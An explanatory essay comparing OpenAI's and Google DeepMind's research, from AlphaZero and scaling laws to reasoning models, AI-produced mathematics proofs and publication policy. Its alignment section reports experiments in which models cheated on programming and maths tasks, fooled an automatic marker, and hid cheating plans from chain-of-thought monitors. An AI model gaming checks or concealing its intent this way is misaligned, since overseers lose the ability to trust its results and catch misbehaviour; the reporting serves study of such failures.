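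2. **Search.** The program simulates many continuations from the position. It favours moves that the network rates as likely, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not yet tried often. The share of simulations that went to each move gives a second set of probabilities, **π**.
3. **Play.** The program picks a move according to **π**, does the same for the other side, and carries on until the game ends with a result *z*.
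4. **Update.** The training program adjusts the network to reduce the loss (*z* − *v*)² − **π**ᵀ log **p**, plus a small penalty on large internal numbers. The improved network then plays the next games.

The first part of the loss pulls the predicted result towards the real one. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the squared error is 0.64. The second part pulls the network's move probabilities towards the search's. If the search gave a move 60% of its simulations and the network gave it a probability of 10%, that move adds about 1.38 to the loss. Raising the network's probability to 60% would reduce this to 0.31.

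The loop improves play because looking ahead usually finds better moves than the network's first guess. Training the network to predict the moves found by the search gives the next search a better starting point. The game results keep the network and the search from reinforcing each other's errors.

AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a leading chess program, after four hours of training. The training used 5,000 of Google's TPU chips to generate games and 64 newer ones to train the network, hardware that few other labs could have supplied. In a 100-game match against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 28 games and drew the rest, while examining 80,000 positions a second to Stockfish's 70 million. Chess programmers complained that the match conditions handicapped Stockfish, but AlphaZero also won a longer rematch on fairer terms. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) credits AlphaZero with showing for the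 first time that a game program could be both general and strong.

AlphaZero was general only across board games. It needs an exact simulator, so that it can try moves freely, and a result that nobody disputes. Neither is available when someone wants help with a letter or a business plan.

### AlphaFold 2

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's greatest scientific success, predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence of amino acids, a problem biologists had worked on for half a century. DeepMind trained it mainly on structures that experimenters had already determined, so it learned from correct answers rather than through self-play. Rothman (2023), in *Starting at Go*, stresses how much it depended on decades of such experiments and on earlier statistical methods.

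One of those methods compares versions of the same protein across species. If two amino acids tend to change together, they probably touch in the folded shape. AlphaFold 2 uses attention, the transformer's central mechanism, to extract such clues and then builds a 3D model from them. Jumper, Evans and colleagues published the design in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (2021).

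The field also had an unusually good test in CASP, a regular contest. Teams predict the shapes of proteins while other groups determine them by experiment, and independent assessors score the predictions, according to *AlphaFold 2 and NMR Spectroscopy*. AlphaFold 2 had a summary score of 244.0 in the 2020 contest, and the runner-up had 92.1, according to *Chemosensory Receptors in Vertebrates*. Hassabis and John Jumper shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for AlphaFold 2.

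AlphaFold 2 is poor evidence for DeepMind's theory that agents learning from reward lead to general intelligence, but much better evidence of the lab's skill at choosing problems. Go and protein folding both had a clear score and an obvious end point, and DeepMind could put a large team on each for years. Text prediction also had a score, but nobody knew how useful a model that scored well would be.

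### The transformer and GPT-3

Before 2017, the standard network for language was the LSTM, which reads a passage one token at a time and keeps a running memory of it. Each step depends on the previous one, so adding chips does little to speed up training on a long passage. *Attention Is All You Need*, a 2017 paper mainly about machine translation by eight researchers working at Google, removed that bottleneck by introducing the transformer, which processes the tokens in a passage in parallel during training.

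In their transformer, the network computes three lists of numbers for each token: a query, a key and a value. It multiplies one token's query by the keys of the other tokens to find which are relevant, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted average of the values. The formula is softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V, where d is the length of a key. A pronoun can draw most of its information from the noun it refers to, even if that noun is far back in the text.

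Google used the transformer in BERT, a 2018 model that learned to fill in missing words. Within about a year, Google was using BERT to help interpret search queries, but the model was not built to write. OpenAI trained its transformer to predict the next token, which lets a model continue any text. Its first GPT, in June 2018, had 117 million parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) and needed extra training for each task. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters the following year, and GPT-3 had 175 billion in May 2020.

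OpenAI had a reason to expect the larger models to perform better. In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues there published scaling laws, fitted formulas that predict a model's error from its size, data and compute. *The Scaling Hypothesis*, a 2020 essay by the independent writer Gwern Branwen, gives the formula for GPT-3 as 2.57 × *C*^−0.048, where *C* is compute in petaflop/s-days (10¹⁵ operations a second for a day). Each tenfold increase in compute lowers the predicted error by about 10%. GPT-3 used 3,640 petaflop/s-days, which gives a predicted error of about 1.73.

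The law could not predict which tasks a model with lower error would be able to do. GPT-3 could translate, do simple arithmetic or unscramble anagrams when given a few examples in its prompt, with no further training. Branwen admits having expected the gains to diminish before models reached GPT-3's size.

### Chinchilla's correction

Kaplan's team had also worked out how to divide extra compute between a bigger model and more data. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large but only 1.8 times as much text. Most labs followed this advice, and by 2021 they had trained several very large models on about 300 billion tokens each.

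DeepMind showed that this was wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. They traced part of the earlier mistake to the learning rate, which controls how much each adjustment changes the network and which engineers normally lower over a run. Kaplan's team had used the same learning-rate schedule for every run, so when they measured models partway through, the rate was still too high. This made short runs look worse than they would have with a schedule matched to their length.

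One of the team's three methods fits a formula for the error *L* of a model with *N* parameters trained on *D* tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

The fitted constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because text is never fully predictable. The second term, A/N^α, is the error added when the model is too small, and the third, B/D^β, is the error added when there is too little training data. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations, so on a fixed compute budget, a larger model must train on less data.

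GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which comes to 6 × (1.75 × 10¹¹) × (3 × 10¹¹), or about 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The usual rule of thumb from Hoffmann's results is 20 tokens per parameter. With D = 20N, the budget becomes 120N², and N works out at about 51 billion. The formula gives these errors for the same compute:

| Division of GPT-3's compute | Parameters | Tokens | Cost of limited size | Cost of limited data | Predicted error |
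|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As OpenAI trained it | 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.002 |
| 20 tokens per parameter | 51 billion | 1.02 trillion | 0.093 | 0.178 | 1.961 |
| Lowest error the formula allows | 25 billion | 2.1 trillion | 0.119 | 0.145 | 1.954 |

GPT-3 was plainly trained on too little data. Errors fall so slowly with scale that the improvement of 0.04 is worth a lot of compute. By the formula, a model trained at 20 tokens per parameter could have matched GPT-3's error with about 40% of the operations. The last two rows also show that the exact ratio matters little near the optimum. The formula comes from one of Hoffmann's three methods, which disagree somewhat about where that optimum lies, and the 20-to-1 rule comes from the other two.

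The team tested the idea by comparing two models trained with equal compute. Gopher, DeepMind's earlier language model, had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6%, Gopher 60.0% and GPT-3 43.9%. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that they made only one comparison at full scale, but the margin was wide, and the smaller model also needed less compute to run.

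*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 20-to-1 rule minimises only training error for a fixed training budget. A company with many users may prefer to train a smaller model for far longer than the rule suggests, because each answer will cost less to produce.

### From human preferences to ChatGPT

A language model that has only been pretrained may respond to a question with more questions instead of an answer. The usual fix in 2022, training the model on human preferences, came from a joint project between OpenAI and DeepMind. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei of OpenAI wrote the 2017 paper, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind, and Tom Brown, then at Google Brain.

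The researchers wanted to train agents on tasks that people can judge but can't easily score. A person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and picked the better one. A second network, the reward model, learned to give each clip a total reward *R*, so that the predicted probability of a person preferring clip 1 is e^R₁/(e^R₁ + e^R₂). With rewards of 2 and 1, it predicts that people will choose the first clip 73% of the time. The agent then practised against the reward model, which can rate millions of attempts without a person judging each one. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip with less than an hour of a person's time.

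The experiments used simulated robots and Atari games, so the method came directly from the DQN tradition. OpenAI then applied it to language. By 2020 the lab was using people's comparisons to train models to summarise text, and in early 2022 it released InstructGPT. Contractors wrote example answers for GPT-3 to imitate and ranked answers it generated. OpenAI trained a reward model to predict those rankings, then used reinforcement learning to train GPT-3 to produce answers that the reward model scored highly. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, released that November, applied nearly the same method to a newer model and gave it a simple chat window.

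DeepMind also used human feedback to train a chatbot, Sparrow, which was based on Chinchilla and could search the web for evidence. It published a paper on Sparrow in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT came out, but never made the chatbot available to the public.

### Did Google hold back a chatbot?

*Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking* (Kan, Brookhart and colleagues, 2026) claims that DeepMind had a chatbot a year before ChatGPT but could not release it because Google feared for its core business. The source is a post on X by a DeepMind veteran who now leads OpenAI's coding product. He was in a position to know, but the story makes OpenAI, his current employer, look good.

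DeepMind and Google both had chatbots before OpenAI released ChatGPT. DeepMind's Gopher paper of December 2021 includes conversations with a version of the model prompted to act as a chatbot. Google had announced LaMDA, a model built for conversation, in May 2021, and in 2022 it let small numbers of people try it in restricted demonstrations. Two of the engineers behind LaMDA had pushed for a wider release, and left in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI.

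It is less clear that these chatbots were comparable to ChatGPT. When Google released Bard in March 2023, it ran on a lightweight version of LaMDA, and most reviewers thought it was worse than ChatGPT. The full model may have been better, but outsiders never had the chance to test it.

Google probably had mixed motives for holding back its chatbots. CNBC reported in December 2022 that Jeff Dean had told staff the company had more reputation to lose from wrong answers than a start-up did. Hassabis has since described Google's position on generative AI as a "classic innovator's dilemma", according to Fortune (2026), which suggests that Google also worried about its search business. The two concerns are hard to separate, since people use Google Search because they trust its answers. There is little evidence that any of the chatbots Google held back was a finished rival to ChatGPT.

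### Was it taste?

Branwen argues that OpenAI won because it believed in scale before anyone else would fund it. On this account, DeepMind thought general intelligence would need many separate inventions, each modeled on a brain function, and was willing to scale one up once it worked. OpenAI bet that simple networks would develop most of those abilities by themselves if they were big enough. In a later essay, *Is OpenAI OK?*, Branwen calls this early belief in scale "taste" and names Sutskever, Kaplan, Amodei and Alec Radford, the first GPT's main author, among those who had it.

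The strongest evidence for this view is that DeepMind could have afforded to train GPT-3 but chose other projects. *The Scaling Hypothesis* estimates that GPT-3 used only about twice the compute of AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind trained in 2017. Lack of knowledge was not the obstacle either, since researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published an early scaling-law paper in 2017 and Baidu did not build a model like GPT-3.

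In *Why didn't DeepMind build GPT3?*, a former DeepMind researcher gives an explanation less flattering to both labs. GPT-3 had no target comparable to beating a Go champion. It also needed a lot of engineering, which academic reviewers tend to dismiss, and DeepMind rewarded papers in top journals. OpenAI had fewer people with an academic background and, in 2019, needed to prove itself. Branwen says in passing that OpenAI could never have beaten DeepMind at DeepMind's own approach, so it had little to lose. A lab in that position will take bigger risks whether or not its research judgment is good.

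OpenAI's other projects also suggest that luck played some part in its success with language models. It spent years on a robot hand and on agents for the video game Dota 2. The agents beat the world champions, but neither project led to a lasting line of products, and OpenAI had closed its robotics team by 2021.

Branwen's predictions about OpenAI's rivals were less accurate. In the 2020 essay, Branwen argued that they lacked "the courage of their convictions" and would not try to overtake OpenAI until it was too late. According to DeepMind's paper on Gopher, the lab trained that model in November and December 2020, about six months after GPT-3 appeared. When DeepMind published the results a year later, Fortune (2021) reported that Gopher was significantly more accurate than existing models on many tasks. A few months after that, DeepMind corrected OpenAI's scaling law. OpenAI's early belief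 in scale therefore gave it a lead in language models of perhaps a year and a half, at least in published results, and DeepMind ended that lead before ChatGPT existed.

DeepMind and Google did not release their models to the public. In May 2022, Branwen's *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited* predicted that the big companies would remain too afraid of bad publicity to do so. ChatGPT scared them into it within months. Branwen later called this the essay's most important wrong prediction, and added that nobody inside OpenAI had foreseen the chatbot's popularity either. Research taste explains GPT-3 fairly well, but it explains ChatGPT's success much less because OpenAI did not anticipate that success.

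### Who invented the gains, and who used them

Researchers can partly measure how much individual methods contributed to progress in language models. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) is the source of a much-cited estimate that better methods made training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find out which methods were responsible. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed. Most improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The tested improvements that work equally well at any size had a combined effect of less than a factor of ten.

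Two larger changes save more as compute grows. Extrapolating to 2023 levels of compute, the researchers estimate that moving from LSTMs to transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of 352, and that moving from Kaplan's split of the compute budget between model size and training data to Chinchilla's cut it by another factor of 3.7. All other improvements contributed a factor of 2.6, for a combined gain of about 3,360. On a logarithmic scale, which is appropriate because the gains multiply, the transformer accounts for 72% of the total and the two changes together account for 88%.

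Google made the first of these changes and DeepMind made the second, which partly corrected a mistake by OpenAI. If the numbers are even roughly right, Google, including DeepMind, had produced most of the efficiency gains behind the popular chatbot that OpenAI released first.

The numbers are uncertain, though. The largest transformer in the experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than GPT-3, and a small change in the fitted curve for LSTMs would change the result considerably. The Chinchilla figure assumes that every lab had followed Kaplan's advice. The analysis also omits post-training, where OpenAI's work on human feedback would count.

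The most useful part of the finding is that the transformer's advantage grew with scale. It needed about 8 times less compute than an LSTM to reach a modest level of error, and 29 times less to reach a better one. A lab that ran only small tests would have badly underrated it. This gives some support to Branwen, because someone had to pay for a large model before there was evidence for large models. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that the pattern may also exist because compute grew every year, so researchers looked for methods that suited large scale and might have found different ones if compute had stayed flat.

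DeepMind could exploit its own inventions when the goal was clear. It extended self-play from Go to chess and shogi, and turned AlphaFold into a tool used by biologists around the world. DeepMind and Google were slower when they could learn a method's value only after an expensive training run with no defined goal, or after millions of people had tried the result. OpenAI was better placed in both cases because it had less reputation to protect and no search business.

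OpenAI could also read nearly all the research it needed. Google published the transformer, and eight months before ChatGPT, DeepMind published Chinchilla in full, including the constants. A lab that publishes its research can keep its lead only until competitors act on it, which took a year in the transformer's case.

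## Research since ChatGPT: reasoning, coding, world models and science

Both labs now build their main models in broadly the same way, but they differ in what other research they fund. OpenAI has put most of its effort into language models and agents built from them. Google DeepMind has an equally ambitious language-model programme, but it also funds research on simulated worlds, robots and scientific problems, some of which may be used in Gemini.

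### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, in September 2024. Before answering, o1 writes a long chain of thought in which it can try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Earlier models could do some of this when a user told them to think step by step. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to reason in ways that lead to correct answers. On the 2024 AIME, a difficult American school mathematics exam, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems on average, and o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each.

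OpenAI kept the training method to itself, but the Chinese lab DeepSeek published a working recipe for a similar model in January 2025. After the model has tried a problem many times, each attempt gets a score:

A = (r − average r) / standard deviation of r

Here r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the average covers all attempts at the same problem. Training makes attempts with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is +1.73 for a correct attempt and −0.58 for a wrong one. If all 16 attempts succeed or all 16 fail, the model learns nothing from the problem.

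This explains why models improved first at mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. It also explains why reasoning models still need good pretraining. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries has only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once in 16 attempts. If better pretraining raises its success rate to one in 20, that chance becomes 56%, so reinforcement learning is much more likely to have a correct attempt to reward.

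The o1 model also gave labs a new use for compute. Its accuracy rose steadily as OpenAI gave it more thinking time, although each further gain required multiplying that time. Google released an experimental thinking model within three months, and Anthropic followed in February 2025. Reasoning models are therefore the clearest decisive advance since ChatGPT, but they gave OpenAI a much shorter lead than the transformer could have given Google.

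OpenAI's bet will fully succeed only if the skills a model learns on checkable problems carry over to work that a program can't check. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, considers the possibility that they won't, and that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding. Coding agents already apply some of these skills to ordinary office work, so the transfer is at least partial.

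### OpenAI's concentration on language models

OpenAI's emphasis on reasoning weakened its pretraining. Its largest pretraining project after GPT-4, called Orion internally, was released in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. The model was expensive to run and improved less on GPT-4 than GPT-4 had on GPT-3, and OpenAI withdrew it from developers within five months. In December 2025 Mark Chen said that OpenAI had lost some of its strength in pretraining while it concentrated on reasoning, and that he and Jakub Pachocki had spent six months rebuilding it. OpenAI's pretraining seems to have recovered, since the company partly credits it for GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot tell how much it contributed.

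According to a Financial Times report, based on interviews with ten current and former employees and summarised by TechBriefly, OpenAI had refused or cut back requests for resources from researchers working outside language models. The teams behind its video generator, Sora, and its image generator, DALL-E, were short of resources, and OpenAI had wound down several non-language projects in a reorganisation.

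Jerry Tworek, who had led the development of o1, left OpenAI in January 2026 after nearly seven years. He told colleagues he wanted to explore "types of research that are hard to do at OpenAI". Chen told the Financial Times that the company remained committed to long-term foundational research, and that putting research into products improved the science by speeding up feedback and learning.

Chen answers a slightly different complaint from Tworek's. Hundreds of millions of people use ChatGPT, so products give OpenAI quick feedback on language models, but they give very little on a method that is years away from any product. Tworek's account is worth taking seriously because he had just led the kind of research he said had become difficult, though former employees may exaggerate and a lab has to turn down most proposals.

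### The funnel into Gemini

Koray Kavukcuoglu describes Google DeepMind's research as a funnel. Many researchers explore algorithms, network designs and training methods, and the lab gradually builds the ones that pass its tests into Gemini. He explained the system to the mathematician Hannah Fry on the lab's podcast, and DeepTech深科技's *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026) summarises their conversation.

Fry had asked whether concentrating on Gemini might make Google miss the next breakthrough. Kavukcuoglu answered that Gemini's architecture keeps changing. It differs from the one Google used six months earlier, which differed from the one before, and he expects Google will probably use a different one in five years. While one team builds the current generation, others work on the next two. Each generation draws on at least a year of research, and Google may release six models in that time.

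This schedule makes current results a poor guide to current research. Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times that Google had identified the investments it needed and placed the right bets six or seven months earlier, and that these had then succeeded one after another, so its improvement had not happened overnight (موريس, 2026, *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*). The interview appeared on 29 November, so he meant choices made around late April and May. By the same reckoning, choices Google made in November 2026 would begin to show in early summer 2027.

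The head of a lab naturally prefers to credit good results to good judgment, but the timing fits what outsiders saw, including Google's coding push that spring.

Google explores many research ideas and develops only a few, so it has to pick the right ones. Small experiments can mislead it, as they would have with the transformer. Google therefore needs to test a few unusual ideas at large scale before the evidence justifies the expense. Those tests compete for chips with the next Gemini model, and the managers who allocate the chips are also responsible for delivering that model.

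### The failure of Gemini 3.5 Pro

Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro at its developer conference in May 2026 and promised it for June. By August it had missed three deadlines, including the June date and one in mid-July, according to Nolan. Three DeepMind engineers blamed the delays on a failure to prioritize coding, which one of them traced back to the summer of 2025.

Coding turned out to matter far beyond software companies. An agent that can write and run programs can also organise files, analyse a spreadsheet or prepare a report, and Anthropic and OpenAI built general office tools on the technology behind their coding products. Programming also provides tasks with checkable results, which reinforcement learning needs. A lab that neglected coding in 2025 was therefore behind on every kind of agent a year later. One engineer told Nolan that "by the time you realize something like that…a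 number of months have passed."

Google had begun to correct the mistake well before the missed deadlines. *Google shipped four Gemini Flash models in 106 days* (Shao, 2026) collects reports that Google moved researchers and compute to coding from the start of 2026. By April it had a special coding team, with Sergey Brin and Kavukcuoglu directly involved.

The improvement reached the small models first. Flash, Google's line of fast, cheap models, takes less of the limited supply of compute to modify than Pro does, so several teams could test changes in parallel. By September, Gemini 3.8 Flash passed about 74% of its runs on DeepSWE, a test in which agents make requested changes to existing software. Anthropic's larger Claude Opus 5 did about as well but cost $11.84 a task, compared with $2.36 for Flash.

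These gains made 3.5 Pro harder to justify. Google discarded several candidates for the model because they did not improve enough on Flash, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Shao cites. A flagship that is slower and more expensive than the small model has to be clearly better, and Flash kept improving while Google worked on Pro. Google eventually cancelled 3.5 Pro, and the Gemini 4 models took its place that autumn.

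So the neglect of coding probably caused the delays, as the engineers said, but the cancellation was also partly due to the success of the effort to fix it. In August, a Google spokesperson accepted that the company needed to improve in coding and agents. Both the mistake and its correction took months to show fully in Google's flagship models.

### Simulated worlds, robots and science

AlphaZero could teach itself chess because it had a perfect simulator, but nobody has one for a kitchen or a warehouse. A world model is an attempt to learn a simulator from data. Given a scene and an action, it predicts what happens next.

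Google DeepMind calls its world models Genie. The August 2025 version, Genie 3, generates a scene from a written description. A user can move through the scene in real time, and it stays consistent for a few minutes. Google DeepMind also has SIMA, an agent that plays and learns in virtual 3D worlds, and Gemini Robotics, which turns camera images and instructions into a robot's movements. If the three can be combined, SIMA's successors could practise in endless generated worlds and use what they learn to control a robot.

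That depends on the generated worlds being accurate as well as convincing. Kavukcuoglu told Fry that a model can already produce a realistic video of falling water, but that working out the water's speed, pressure and effect on nearby objects is much harder. He wants future models to be accurate enough for engineering. An agent trained in a world with slightly wrong friction will learn a way of walking that makes a real robot fall over.

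OpenAI once took a similar approach, describing video generators as a promising path towards simulators of the physical world when it introduced Sora in February 2024. Two years later, according to the Financial Times, Sora's team could not get the resources it wanted. The sharpest difference between the two research programmes is probably that Google DeepMind is investing in the possibility that general intelligence needs an understanding of the physical world that text does not supply, while OpenAI is spending very little on it.

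In science, Google DeepMind still builds specialised systems like AlphaFold. AlphaGenome, introduced in 2025, predicts how changes in DNA affect the way genes work. OpenAI mostly gives scientists its general models. The specialised approach works when a problem has plenty of data and a clear way to score answers, as protein folding did. OpenAI's approach depends on general models becoming good enough to make specialised ones unnecessary, which has largely happened in mathematics.

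### Mathematics, where both labs tried the same thing

In 2024 Google DeepMind entered two specialised systems, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. They achieved a silver-medal score of 28 out of 42 points, but experts first had to translate the problems into formal language, and one solution took three days.

A year later both labs used general language models, which read the problems and wrote their proofs in English within the contest's time limit. Both solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points, enough for gold. OpenAI announced its result first, after three former medallists marked its answers. Google DeepMind waited for the Olympiad's own markers, so its score is slightly more reliable. Because the scores were equal, the contest did not show which lab was ahead. In 2026 both labs moved on to problems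 that nobody had solved.

| Date | Result | Lab and system | Human part | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Olympiad, 35 of 42 points | OpenAI, experimental reasoning model | No help during the contest | Three former medallists |
| July 2025 | Olympiad, 35 of 42 points | Google DeepMind, Gemini Deep Think | General hints and example solutions beforehand | Official markers |
| September 2026 | Navier–Stokes problem | OpenAI, unreleased model running about 10,000 agents | Staff chose the problems and directed the agents | Lean |
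| October 2026 | 372 open problems | OpenAI, unreleased model | One prompt for most results | Complete Lean proofs for 42% |
| November 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Anthropic, Claude | Months of guidance from Levent Alpöge | Lean, with several independent checkers |
| November 2026 | Six papers, two of them on factoring | Google, Cogentic running on Gemini 4 | Problem statements only | Written proofs |
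| December 2026 | One case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture | Google DeepMind, Cogentic and Aletheia 2 running on an internal Gemini 4 | Guidance from Carlo Pagano | Lean |

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. The author writes each step of a proof as code, and a small program accepts the step only if it follows from the earlier ones. People still have to check that the code expresses the intended theorem.

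OpenAI's agents proved that a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether this was possible. Agents on an internal model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" found the proof in about 88 hours, and Astra formalized it in Lean in another 17, according to an OpenAI statement quoted in Willison's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). OpenAI put the cost in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) called the result by far the most important proof that AI had found.

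OpenAI had started work after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, which carry a $1 million prize each. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had spent almost a year on related work using Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Buckmaster complained that OpenAI had sent its first prompt only after information about their work reached it. OpenAI told him that its model did not look up user data, but did not answer when he asked whether it had trained on their Codex sessions. The proof is correct either way, but the dispute affects how much credit OpenAI's system deserves for the discovery, since knowing that a problem has just become solvable helps anyone decide where to spend millions of dollars.

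On 6 October OpenAI published 722 papers on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math*, an audit by Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), reports that OpenAI had given its model about 4,000 problems, so the model succeeded on roughly 9% of them. OpenAI regards 63% of the 372 as fully solved, and it soon withdrew three proofs and repaired 14. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took the equivalent of three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that this cost between $100 and $1,000.

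The best result is a proof by OpenAI's model that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros govern how regularly the prime numbers occur, and the Riemann hypothesis is that all the nontrivial ones have a real part of exactly 1/2. The proof implies that the number of primes below a large number *x* differs from the standard estimate by at most roughly *x*^(7/8), compared with roughly *x*^(1/2) if the Riemann hypothesis is true. For *x* = 10¹⁶, these limits are about 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

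The quasi-Riemann hypothesis is much weaker than the full Riemann hypothesis, but Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University told Quanta Magazine that most consequences of the full hypothesis already follow from it (*AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?*, 2026). Number theorists who worked through the proof found that it combines well-known ideas in a surprising way but introduces no new concepts.

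**The Riemann hypothesis.** Alpöge proved the hypothesis with Anthropic's Claude and released the proof on 20 November as 17 million lines of Lean. Neither Google DeepMind's system nor OpenAI's proved it. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting to the one where the argument worked, and that he credited Claude with a crucial suggestion near the end. Written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

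The checking took a day. Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) lists what volunteers confirmed:

1. The formal statement is the Riemann hypothesis.
2. The code compiles.
3. The code proves that statement and not a subtly different one.
4. Several independently written checkers accept the proof.

The proof could now be wrong only if all those checkers had unnoticed faults at once, as Williams points out.

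On 25 November Google Research, a separate division from Google DeepMind, posted six papers that Cogentic, a system of cooperating agents, had produced from the problem statements alone. One gives a method for splitting large numbers into prime factors, with the first improvement since 1992 in the proven speed of methods that use random choices. 杨 (2026) explains in *谷歌研究院发布6篇由AI完成的数学论文，包含数论、博弈论、图论* that the method has no practical use, because a constant in its running time is about 105, compared with about 1.92 for the method people use now.

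A week later Google DeepMind proved one case of the Cohen–Lenstra conjecture. Ordinary whole numbers split into primes in only one way, but this fails in some larger number systems. In the system that adds √−5 to the whole numbers, for example, 6 is both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5) × (1 − √−5). Mathematicians measure this failure with the class group. Its 5-torsion consists of the elements whose fifth power is the identity, the group's equivalent of 1.

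In 1984, Henri Cohen and Hendrik Lenstra predicted that the average size of this 5-torsion is exactly 2 in imaginary quadratic fields, number systems built on the square root of a negative number. The size is 1 if only the identity qualifies, and otherwise 5 or a higher power of 5. The average would be 2 if, for example, the 5-torsion had size 1 in three-quarters of the fields and size 5 in the rest. Harold Davenport and Hans Heilbronn had already settled the corresponding case for 3-torsion in 1971. For 5-torsion, nobody had even shown that the average is finite, according to 新智元's *谷歌隐藏版Gemini 4 攻破菲奖级数论难题！261页论文通过Lean验证* (2026).

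Radar Digital's *DeepMind claims proof of the Cohen-Lenstra conjecture* (2026) reports that Cogentic made the initial discovery and developed it under the guidance of Carlo Pagano, a mathematician at Concordia University and Google DeepMind. Pagano also used another agent, Aletheia 2. Lean accepted the main theorems with no extra assumptions.

Judged by dates, OpenAI was ahead of Google in this work in 2026. It settled a well-known conjecture of Paul Erdős in May, and Google's two big releases came 11 and 12 weeks after the Navier–Stokes proof. But the dates are only a rough measure of ability, because the labs chose their own problems and spent unknown amounts on failed attempts. Anthropic proved the most famous theorem of all with the most human guidance, and nobody knows how Gemini or OpenAI's internal model would have done with months of help from an expert like Alpöge. These results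 do establish that both labs have general models able to do original mathematics, and that specialised provers no longer give Google DeepMind the advantage they did in 2024.

### Alignment research

Both labs also study how to keep such systems doing what people intend. OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team in 2023, promised it a fifth of the compute the company had secured by then, and dissolved it within a year after both its leaders left. Much of OpenAI's later work on this problem has concerned the chain of thought, where researchers may be able to read a model's plans. In a 2025 experiment, OpenAI found that one model could catch another cheating on programming tasks by reading its reasoning. When OpenAI trained the cheating model not to express plans to cheat, it often kept cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI concluded that labs should avoid training a model's reasoning in this way.

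Google DeepMind has worked more on interpretability, the study of a network's internal activity, and on the dangers that arise when agents interact. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, describes an experiment in which the lab gave 100 Gemini agents 71 mathematical conjectures and told them not to cheat. One agent found a way to fool the automatic marker, and the trick spread through the group in 27 minutes. In the end, 14% of the agents cheated and about a quarter reported the cheating. A false proof could spread in the same way through systems like Cogentic, where many agents work together.

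The two programmes overlap, and in July 2025 researchers from both labs signed a joint paper urging developers to keep chains of thought readable. OpenAI's programme has been less stable, with reorganisations and the departures of 2026, though Google DeepMind has lost staff too. Nolan reports that Alex Turner resigned in June over Google's deal with the Pentagon, after more than two years on Google DeepMind's safety team. Alignment research has no accepted score, so it is hard to say which lab is ahead. Its effect on the race is easier to see, because a lab that cannot control its best model may have to delay it, as OpenAI did with Astra.

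### What the labs still publish

OpenAI stopped publishing full descriptions of its main models when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. It withheld the model's size, design, training data and compute from the technical report, citing competition and safety. Google's Gemini reports have also left out the number of parameters and most training details. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had begun delaying "strategic" papers on generative AI by six months and requiring more approvals before publication.

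Google DeepMind still publishes more science than OpenAI, and it generally describes its specialised systems in enough detail for others to build on, as it did with AlphaFold 2. But it has become slower to share even this work. AlphaFold 3 appeared in May 2024, and biologists had to wait six months for the code.

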